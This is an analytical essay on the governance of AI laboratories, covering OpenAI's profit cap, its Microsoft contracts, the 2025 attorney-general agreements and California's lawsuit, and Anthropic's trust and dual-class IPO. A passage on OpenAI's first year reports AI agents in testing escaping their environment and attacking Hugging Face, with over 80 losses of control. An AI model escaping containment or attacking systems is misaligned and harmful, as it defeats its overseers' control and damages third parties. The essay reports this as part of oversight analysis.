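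In this text, Altman came closest to the old promise when he predicted that OpenAI would sometimes need to "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. This could apply in more situations than the Charter's clause, because it doesn't require a rival to be ahead or to share OpenAI's values. But it is a prediction rather than a commitment, and Altman gave no threshold for when collaboration would become necessary.

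Altman also left out the Charter's definition of AGI and its fiduciary duty to humanity. He added a principle that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and not be left to AI laboratories alone. Another principle, "adaptability", commits OpenAI to being transparent "about when, how, and why our operating principles change". Outsiders can check whether OpenAI keeps that promise. Altman's own text falls short of it, because he did not mention the Charter or explain what happened to its clause on rivals.

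### The cap on investors' returns

In 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computing than donors were likely to give, so it created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and expected to set lower caps for later ones. An investor who had put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and the nonprofit would get anything beyond that. OpenAI had done what Hart and Moore's footnote suggests, selling a share of the profits while keeping control. In its 2023 essay, OpenAI said the cap would share the benefits with society and reduce the temptation to release something catastrophically dangerous in pursuit of unlimited profit.

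Few investments return 100 times their cost, so the cap would matter only if OpenAI became extraordinarily profitable, which is also when the public would most need a share. Later terms weakened the cap in that case. *The Economist* reported in 2023 that the limits would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a limit of 100 times the investment would exceed 600 times after ten years and 3,800 times after twenty.

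OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary stock. In a letter to employees that May, Altman wrote that the cap "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but not in a world of many AGI companies.

Altman's argument is only partly convincing. If competition keeps returns modest, a cap costs investors nothing, and OpenAI could have left it in place. Removing the cap would be worthwhile mainly if returns might exceed it. Altman also called the structure complex, which is a better reason to remove the cap. Investors with different caps hold different claims on profits, so their stakes are hard to price and to list on a stock exchange.

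The nonprofit received stock in place of its claim on everything above the cap. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) puts the nonprofit's stake at about a quarter of the company. As a simplified example of the exchange, suppose the caps had entitled investors to $100 billion in total and the nonprofit to everything beyond that.

| Total profit paid out | Nonprofit's share under the cap | Nonprofit's share with a quarter of the stock |
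|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $0 | $12.5 billion |
| $133 billion | $33 billion | $33 billion |
| $1 trillion | $900 billion | $250 billion |

With stock, the nonprofit does better if OpenAI is an ordinary success and much worse if it transforms the economy. The real difference at the highest values is smaller than in the table, because new investors added to the total OpenAI could owe and the caps were due to rise. But the founders had designed the cap for the outcome in the last row, where removing it cost the nonprofit most.

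### The AGI clause in the Microsoft contracts

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows a clause that limited what Microsoft received in return. OpenAI would license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies", so Microsoft's commercial rights would not extend to AGI itself. OpenAI later said, in a public account of its structure, that the nonprofit's board would decide when AGI had arrived.

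The clause could have kept the most powerful system out of one company's hands, but the Charter's definition of AGI was a poor trigger for a contract because experts could disagree about how to apply it. They could dispute whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical labor, or whether a system outperforms a person if it is better but costs more. The board also had an interest in the answer, because declaring AGI would free OpenAI from its largest commercial partner.

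The companies reportedly chose a different test in 2023. According to documents that The Information described and Willison cites, they would consider AGI achieved only once OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

An accountant could apply this test more easily than the Charter's definition, although "able to generate" still requires a forecast. But the test measures profit rather than capability. A company might earn $100 billion from advertising without a system that can do most human work, and a company with such a system might earn little if its competitors had one too. The test's threshold also came from the profit cap, so once OpenAI removed the cap, the test had no threshold unless the contract also stated the sum.

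In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights to OpenAI's models until the panel verified AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could therefore no longer end those rights by its own declaration. The companies did not publish the definition of AGI that the panel would apply.

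On February 27, 2026, they announced that the definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later they apparently dropped both. Under terms Microsoft (2026) announced on April 27, its license runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, up to a total limit and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude from that phrase that the AGI clause is gone.

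The change gave both companies certainty and avoided a dispute over the panel's verdict. The public also gained something, since OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. But if OpenAI builds AGI before 2032, Microsoft will apparently have a license to it, which the 2019 clause was meant to prevent. The two companies did not need the public's consent to make the change, like the printer and publisher in Grossman and Hart's example.

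### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board clearly had the legal power to do this under the original bylaws, which let it remove any officer "with or without cause". The four directors other than Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were a majority of the six-member board.

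Altman returned within five days. Microsoft had offered jobs to him, Brockman and anyone who followed them, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. Investors pressed for his return. Many employees also had money at stake in an upcoming share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board.

Hart and Moore define ownership as the right to exclude people from an asset. That right gives the owner power only over people who need the asset. OpenAI's board could shut employees out of the company, but they could have continued their work at Microsoft, which had a license to much of OpenAI's technology and the computers to run it. The board could not have stopped them by contract either, since California law voids most noncompete agreements.

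*Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, discusses "amoral drift", in which managers abandon social aims out of concern for the stock price. OpenAI had no listed stock, but employees who hoped to sell their shares had a similar reason to protect the company's value.

The two sides also disagreed about what the mission required. In their letter, the employees complained that directors had told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The directors had some support in the texts. The certificate required OpenAI to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and under the Charter, OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve this. During the crisis, the board reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger. Employees who thought OpenAI was the best hope for safe AGI could also defend their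 reading.

Money does not always defeat legal control, and it was not the only reason OpenAI's board failed to keep Altman out. The directors gave almost no details of what he had done, so employees who cared about the mission had little reason to side with them. In 2024 a law firm's review found that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The Novo Nordisk Foundation replaced a company's directors with much less trouble, but it had commercial reasons that other investors could accept. OpenAI's board was trying to overrule investors, staff and its main supplier of computing at once, and it had no successor they would follow.

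### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, gave it $38 million in its early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He left the board in 2018 and founded xAI in 2023. In 2024 he sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, alleging that they had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit working for the public and then turned it into a business that made them rich. He also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had helped them.

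Fortune (2025) reported that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued. She indicated that the outcome would depend on whether Elon Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. In a motion that October, OpenAI (2025) argued that there was no such trust, and that Musk lacked standing in any case.

OpenAI's bylaws support both sides of the argument over whether donors could control how their money was used. The bylaws gave OpenAI "complete control and discretion over the use of all contributions it receives" unless the board decided otherwise, which suggests that donors had no say. But the section on grants also refers to "any charitable trust imposed on such funds", so the drafters knew that some of the money might come with binding conditions.

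Musk argued that a California statute exempted him from the usual rule against lawsuits by donors because OpenAI had solicited and then misused his gifts, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). Of his original 26 claims, OpenAI (2026) listed four that remained for trial in April 2026. In the same filing, the company complained that Musk had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and substituted new ones just before trial. By then he was asking for about $150 billion to go to charity and for OpenAI's for-profit structure to end.

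The trial lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyers questioned Brockman about an old journal entry in which he wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit company and cut Musk out. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had himself demanded control of OpenAI and had stopped funding it when they refused.

The nine jurors did not have to choose between these accounts because they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late on both claims before them, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim against Microsoft failed for the same reason. The jury returned its verdict on May 18, 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours.

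The trust claim had a three-year limit, and the parties disputed when the three years began. OpenAI pointed out that Musk had stopped donating in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he could not have known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he claimed had removed the profit caps. The claim about the caps is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI was still publicly describing the cap in 2023, and Altman called the capped structure "current" in May 2025.

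The jury was only advisory, so the judge could have rejected its verdict. She adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, saying, "There's a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). She suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, on which appeal courts usually defer. The unusual procedure could still matter on appeal. Shari Diamond, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law that an advisory verdict technically has "no standing" with a higher court, which leaves only the judge's own findings to defend (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

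Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision "substantive" because he thought Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Swift (2026) reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* that Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal in late May and that his antitrust claims might still lead to a second phase of the case.

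Savitt's point about delay is strong against Musk, who knew OpenAI well and sued only after founding a rival. But a short deadline is a problem in cases of mission drift generally, because a donor's suit can seem premature until it is too late. OpenAI changed in steps over ten years. A donor who sued in 2019 would have heard that nothing had been lost, because the nonprofit still controlled everything and the cap protected the public. A donor who waited until the loss was obvious would have heard that the change began in 2019 and the deadline had passed. California gives its attorney general ten years to bring such a case.

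The court did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether a donor in his position could enforce one, or whether OpenAI had broken any promise by building a business. It also did not decide what "open source" and "when applicable" had required. University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* argues that the case shows how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its rules. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who did not need to prove standing, had negotiated their own terms with OpenAI seven months before the verdict.

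## OpenAI: the 2025 agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation based in California, so the attorneys general of both states had a role in supervising it. Delaware considers all of humanity to be the beneficiaries its attorney general represents in this case.

### From the first plan to the final structure

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the business by itself. The nonprofit would become a minority stockholder and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science.

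Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review that October, when the plan had only been reported in the news. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal, and worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. In May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It did not concede that the first plan had been unlawful. In a letter to Bonta that month, OpenAI (2025) wrote that many of its critics' legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

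Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on October 27, 2025. The next day, Jennings issued a statement of no objection with similar conditions, and OpenAI completed its recapitalization, exchanging its old ownership stakes for new ones. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the company had made several changes after talking to the two offices and that these changes had made it better.

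Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and three other advocates, compares the result with the old structure and the abandoned plan:

| | 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's power over the business | Full control | That of a minority stockholder | Appoints directors and can veto on safety grounds |
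| Mission comes before profit | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's reported stake | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | About $30 billion, or 9–19% | About $130 billion, or 26%, plus a warrant |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No, apart from its safety veto and its power over directors |

The coalition called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan but still "inherently contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission".

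### What the foundation received

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about 26 percent of the PBC, which the deal valued at roughly $500 billion. It also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole right to appoint the PBC's directors and a right to remove them.

Other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26 percent against a removal, about nine tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement. Investors therefore can't take over the board, though they could remove a director who they think gave up too much profit for the mission. An initial public offering (IPO) would make removal easier if it reduced the Foundation's percentage. The California memorandum doesn't require the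 Foundation to keep a minimum stake, whereas the Carlsberg Foundation's charter sets a minimum share of the company's capital that it must hold.

The warrant entitles the Foundation to additional shares if OpenAI's share price rises at least tenfold within fifteen years. If OpenAI issued no new shares, a tenfold rise would make the company worth about $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation would get.

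Critics dispute whether this was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up. Before the deal, the consumer group Public Citizen had urged both attorneys general to reject a $100 billion stake. Its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* argued that OpenAI had plainly been functioning as a for-profit corporation since at least November 2023. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits and other groups, asked Bonta in 2026 for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the planned IPO, according to the Economic Security Project.

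In the Blue Cross conversion, the regulator insisted that charity receive the full value of the business. Requiring the same of OpenAI would have been too much, because outside investors had paid for most of its growth and the Foundation kept a degree of control that the Blue Cross foundations never had. It is harder to say what the nonprofit should have received for its claim on profits above the caps. In the simplified example of the caps, it was entitled to $900 billion out of $1 trillion in profit. Stock would match that only if the warrant raised the nonprofit's stake from about a quarter to 90 percent, which is implausible.

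Not For Private Gain reached no conclusion about the price, because OpenAI had published neither the warrant's terms nor the latest caps. It also warned that, because the warrant had a deadline, delaying a risky model for more testing could cost the Foundation a great deal of money if the share price were close to the target in the fourteenth year.

### Putting the mission first on safety

Under the memorandum published by the California Department of Justice (2025), OpenAI's charter must require the PBC's directors to consider "only the Mission" on safety and security issues, not the financial interests of stockholders or any other interest. Delaware set the same condition. The PBC cannot amend the article of the charter that contains this rule without the Foundation's written approval.

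A court can easily check that the charter contains this rule, but it would have trouble telling whether the directors follow it. Suppose the board shortens a safety test from eight weeks to two because a rival is about to release a similar model. One director might vote for the change to protect the share price, which breaks the rule, while another votes for it because she believes humanity is safer with OpenAI in the lead, which doesn't. The second director could also argue that revenue serves the mission by paying for research. Not For Private Gain calls on the attorneys general to require written reasons at the time of each important safety decision, which would give a court at least some record of the directors' reasoning.

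The directors also have to decide which issues concern safety. Releasing a model clearly does. Lobbying against a safety law might, but the rule does not explicitly cover it, which the coalition regretted. The ordinary duty to balance applies to issues that do not concern safety.

### The committee that can halt a release

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. He may attend all of the PBC's board meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get and any other safety information they receive.

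The committee's veto should be easier to use than the power to remove the chief executive, which the old board tried to use in November 2023. Halting a release does not require finding a new chief executive, and it gives employees much less reason to leave.

But the text gives the committee authority without specifying when to use it. If the committee approved a dangerous model, an attorney general would have to show that its members had breached their fiduciary duty, which is much harder than showing that they had violated a numerical limit. The extent of the veto is also unclear to outsiders, because the memorandum defines it by "current practice prior to the Recapitalization" and by a September 2024 board resolution that OpenAI has not published. A separate contract between the nonprofit and the PBC puts the veto into effect, and California receives a copy.

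The emphasis on releases may prove too narrow. The committee oversees model development as well as deployment, so it can presumably demand safer testing. But halting a release is the only drastic step the clause mentions, and a model can do damage before anyone decides to release it.

### Directors who serve only the nonprofit

The power to appoint the PBC's board means little if the same people sit on both boards. When the deal closed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter was also a director of the PBC. These directors owe the nonprofit loyalty to its mission and owe the PBC a duty to balance the mission with profit. The memorandum requires annual training on the difference, which the PBC's own compliance chief and outside lawyers provide.

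Both states also required a second nonprofit-only director within a year, but their wording differs. Delaware's summary requires at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's memorandum requires "at least one current NFP director" besides Kolter to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, OpenAI could comply only by taking one of those directors off the PBC's board, but if it means a director at the deadline, OpenAI could appoint someone new. Neither text sets a term for the second director.

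A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent. The memorandum's definition of independence excludes employees, managers, and anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgment, but the PBC's board decides who has such a relationship.

### Notice, duration and remedies

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a reduction in its own Class N rights, or a move out of California. The attorney general cannot veto these changes but would have three weeks to go to court. A notice that leaves out material facts does not start the 21-day period. The Foundation must also pay for any experts the state hires to review the change.

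The clause on OpenAI's Charter is weaker. The PBC must publish the Charter, which the memorandum describes as "the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Not For Private Gain reports that a lawyer in Jennings's office called this one of the key concessions, since the Charter includes the promise to stop competing with a safer rival. But the memorandum identifies the Charter by its web address, and neither forbids OpenAI to revise it nor requires notice of revisions. The coalition also points out that the promise is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company. Altman therefore probably did not breach the memorandum when he left the promise out of his principles in April 2026, as long as the Charter stayed on the website.

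The memorandum has no end date and can end only if the attorney general and the nonprofit both consent in writing. That is better than the covenants at Mission Health, most of which weaken after ten years. But a future attorney general could agree to end it without asking anyone else. The Foundation's control and approval rights also last only as long as it holds its Class N shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give up those shares. An attorney general who objected would have to argue that the directors had breached their duty to the mission.

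Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, so the state would presumably ask the court to order OpenAI to comply, as North Carolina has to with HCA. The state agreed not to object to the recapitalization on the condition that OpenAI had disclosed every material fact and that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. If OpenAI hid something important, the state could also reopen that decision, though a court would be reluctant to undo the recapitalization once the public owned shares.

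Most of the clauses contain one part that a court could check and another that someone has to judge:

| Subject | A court could check | Someone must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mission first on safety | Whether the rule is in the charter | Whether an issue concerns safety, and what the directors considered |
| Safety committee | Whether it belongs to the nonprofit, and whether its chair stays off the PBC's board | Whether it should have halted a release |
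| Nonprofit-only directors | How many there are, and when they started | Whether they have any influence |
| Independent majority | Whether a director is an employee or manager | Whether another relationship compromises a director |
| Foundation's use of OpenAI's staff and technology | Whether the PBC charged for it | How much the Foundation reasonably needs |
| Annual public report | Whether the PBC published one | Whether it demonstrates progress toward the mission |
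| Notice to California | Whether it arrived 21 days before the Foundation agreed | Whether it contained all material facts |
| Risks to teenagers | Almost nothing | Whether OpenAI's measures are adequate |

The terms that a court could check mostly concern who holds which position and when documents are due. The terms on how carefully OpenAI develops AI are almost all in the last column. The memorandum at least gives the Foundation's board the decision in one case, when the Foundation and the PBC disagree about the resources the Foundation needs.

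### The first year

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On September 9, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the nonprofit's board, seven weeks before the deadline for appointing a second nonprofit-only director. Because he was new to the board, he meets Delaware's condition, and also California's on the looser reading of "current".

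*OpenAI Report Card*, which critics published a year after the deal, accepts that the appointment met the requirement but calls it the bare minimum. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, including David Vélez and Robin Vince, two bank executives who had joined in July. To replace a PBC director, the other two, Kolter and Christiano, would need the votes of at least four colleagues who sit on that board.

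The report card is less reliable on the safety committee. It criticizes OpenAI for closing several safety teams and claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff and fund the committee properly, but the memorandum contains no such clause. Not For Private Gain had recommended full-time staff and outside experts in 2025, arguing that part-time directors could not supervise a company with thousands of employees. The attorneys general could have made this recommendation a condition, and a minimum budget would have been easy for a court to check.

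Critics also doubt the independence of some directors. According to the report card, about two months after the memorandum OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares. The Sacramento Bee (2026) reported that EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had withheld details of the contract from his office. The timing affects the state's rights because the disclosure condition covers what OpenAI told the state during its review. If the companies were already in material talks in October 2025, OpenAI should have disclosed them. If the talks began later, the contract raises a question about conflicts of interest but not about disclosure.

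OpenAI gives a more favorable account of its conduct. Taylor had described the new structure as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". A spokesperson said that after the July incident the company published a technical report and an independent report, notified the affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a process for disclosing misbehavior by its models. The report card also says that OpenAI asked California's governor for stricter safety rules, including independent audits, but that the company's own reforms are still voluntary.

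### California sues

On November 16, 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and the PBC in the San Francisco Superior Court, which would also hear a dispute over the memorandum. But the legal grounds cited on the first page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* are the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which depends on the memorandum or on OpenAI's charitable status. In the opening paragraphs, the state accuses OpenAI of testing, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous, of breaking its own internal policies and of misleading the public about its safeguards. Those paragraphs do not mention the memorandum.

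"OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety," Bonta wrote in his newsletter, as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). This is close to what the memorandum was meant to prevent. The mission-first rule bars the PBC's directors from doing that for the sake of stockholders. But to prove a breach, the state would need evidence of what the directors considered, and they may never have discussed how engineers isolated a test.

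The evidence required under the other two laws is easier to find. For a claim of deception, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with what happened. For a public nuisance, it has to show that OpenAI interfered with rights that a community shares, whatever the directors were thinking. The remedies are also better than those in the memorandum. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) lists court orders to stop the practices, restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

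The penalties may be small. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000. The total would be much higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI had misled. A court order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than either sum.

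The state's choice of laws suggests that the memorandum was not the most convenient tool for the first serious safety dispute after the deal, but it does not prove that the memorandum failed. Bonta reserved all his rights when he signed it, so he can still bring a separate claim, and the Foundation may be a defendant partly because it controls the PBC. The state could have sued an ordinary company on the same grounds. Four days earlier, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits had used the Unfair Competition Law against five AI developers, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). One of their lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, had signed Not For Private Gain's statement on the restructuring.

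The complaint also points to a weakness in the memorandum's disclosure terms. Senior managers of the PBC must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide "timely information about its operations". Yet Bonta needed a subpoena on September 30 to ask about the incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents. If the memorandum had required OpenAI to report every loss of control within a fixed number of days, the state could have claimed breach without arguing over what "timely" means.

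OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had worked constructively with Bonta's office. He also complained that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Other developers may well have the same problem, which would be a reason to apply the same rules to all of them, but it would not answer the charge that OpenAI misled the public about its own safeguards.

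## Anthropic: a trust that elects the board

California and Delaware could bargain with OpenAI because a charity controls it. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, so no attorney general supervises its mission. Anthropic gave that job to a private body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stock in the company but elect most of its directors. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, it also gave its founders a majority of the stockholders' general votes.

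### A trust with one share

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023. It is a purpose trust under Delaware law, with the same purpose as the company. No particular person is its beneficiary, so someone appointed by its terms or by a judge is responsible for enforcing it in court.

The trustees hold no equity, as Anthropic (2026) noted when Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined them in July. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), they choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying the nominating and governance committee of Anthropic's board. Daniela Amodei, the company's president, sits on that committee. The notice doesn't let the committee veto a candidate, but it gives management a chance to object before the vote.

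The trust's power comes from a single share of a special class, Class T. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document the company filed before selling shares, this class generally elects and removes a majority of the directors but has no other general voting rights and no claim on profits.

The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reported, but only indirectly. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. If the trustees think a model is dangerous, they can advise the directors they elected and replace them if they don't follow the advice. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

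The trustees also need to know about a decision before they can object to it. Under the charter in force before the share offering, Anthropic had to notify the trust before certain events, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, infers in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the notice was meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. An ordinary release of a new model to customers is not one of those two events.

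### Three years to fill four seats

In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board within four years, with its seats phased in as time passed and the company raised money. The trust elected its first director, the software executive Jay Kreps, in 2024, and its second, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, in 2025. In February 2026 the trust gained the right to elect four of the seven directors. Chris Liddell, a former White House official, joined the board that month, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined in April.

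Anthropic thus met its deadline more than a year early. But Kreps resigned in May, and loops found his seat still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by stockholders. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest. In the trust's first three years, its directors had therefore outnumbered the stockholders' directors for only a few weeks. Anthropic had granted the trust the fourth seat, so the trustees were responsible for filling it.

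So far, the trust is known only to have appointed directors and given advice. Two of the directors it appointed, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee, and the trustees wrote a closing commentary for the company's 2026 report on its public benefit. These acts are useful, but they do not show what the trustees would do if management openly defied them.

For most of this time, outsiders could not check the trust's terms. Anthropic had published a summary, but not the trust agreement or a separate voting agreement that may have limited whom the trust could appoint. In early October 2026, loops urged the company to publish both. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic filed the trust agreement and the founders' agreement with the Securities and Exchange Commission on October 26. DeepMind's founders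 never got Google to publish theirs. But Anthropic released the trust agreement when it wanted to sell shares, three years after it began asking the public to rely on the trust.

### Five classes of stock

Anthropic priced the offering on November 18 at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It sold nearly all of the shares, and existing stockholders sold the rest. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion privately. After the banks bought the extra shares they were entitled to, the total came to nearly $120 billion, of which Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion, according to Zinner.

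| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, employees | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Amazon, Google, other business partners, and Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | None, except where the law requires them | Same as Class A |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of seven directors | None |
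| F | A company owned by seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of general votes, including those for the other three directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

After the offering, Amazon owned 14.6 percent of the company and Google owned 13.4 percent, not counting the banks' extra shares. Neither has a general vote. A Class N share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer, so someone who bought Amazon's shares could get votes that Amazon itself cannot use.

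Investors without votes can still influence a company through contracts. Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, though Anthropic blacked out the targets in the filed documents. The Class N stock keeps Google out of board elections, but a director who votes to delay a product may still have to consider what Google will do with its money.

### The founders' majority

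The founders had no extra votes until the offering. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the company planned to give them extra votes to insulate them from stockholder pressure. In the filing, Anthropic described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission," as quoted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Ya Libnan.

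The seven hold their special share through a jointly owned company, the Founder LLC. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, noted that the group excludes Mann, whom Anthropic still considers a co-founder. If no majority of the group agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as the public's Class A votes, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Four founders who agree can therefore direct 50.1 percent of the general vote, and two could do so if only three founders were left in the group.

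New stock cannot dilute this majority, and the founders keep it even if they sell or give away nearly all their other shares. In an ordinary company, someone could stop the founders by buying a majority of the stock, but at Anthropic, a buyer who acquired every Class A share would still have only 49.9 percent of the votes.

The offering also changed who elects the three directors the trust does not choose. Previously, holders of common stock elected two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred stock elected the third. Now the founders can elect all three. The trust's four seats give it a majority, but Zinner notes that filling one of them requires additional approval. Without that approval, the trust could be left with three of six directors, as it was after Kreps resigned.

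Anthropic warned investors in the filing's risk factors that, under this arrangement, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote or a board election. Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* that because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic also counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some requirements for independent directors. It has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the nominating and governance committee, which gives her more say over who joins the board.

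### What happens when the founders leave

The founders' share ends once the group has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. Vonk (2026) read the founders' letter to investors and reports in *Anthropic goes public* that their extra voting power then passes to ordinary stockholders. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust would still elect a majority of the board and ordinary stockholders would elect the rest.

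KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, also a Reuters report, explains that the board would at that point gain another defense by dividing into three groups of similar size, each elected in a different year for a three-year term. Companies once widely used such boards to discourage hostile takeovers, but most large American companies have since dropped them.

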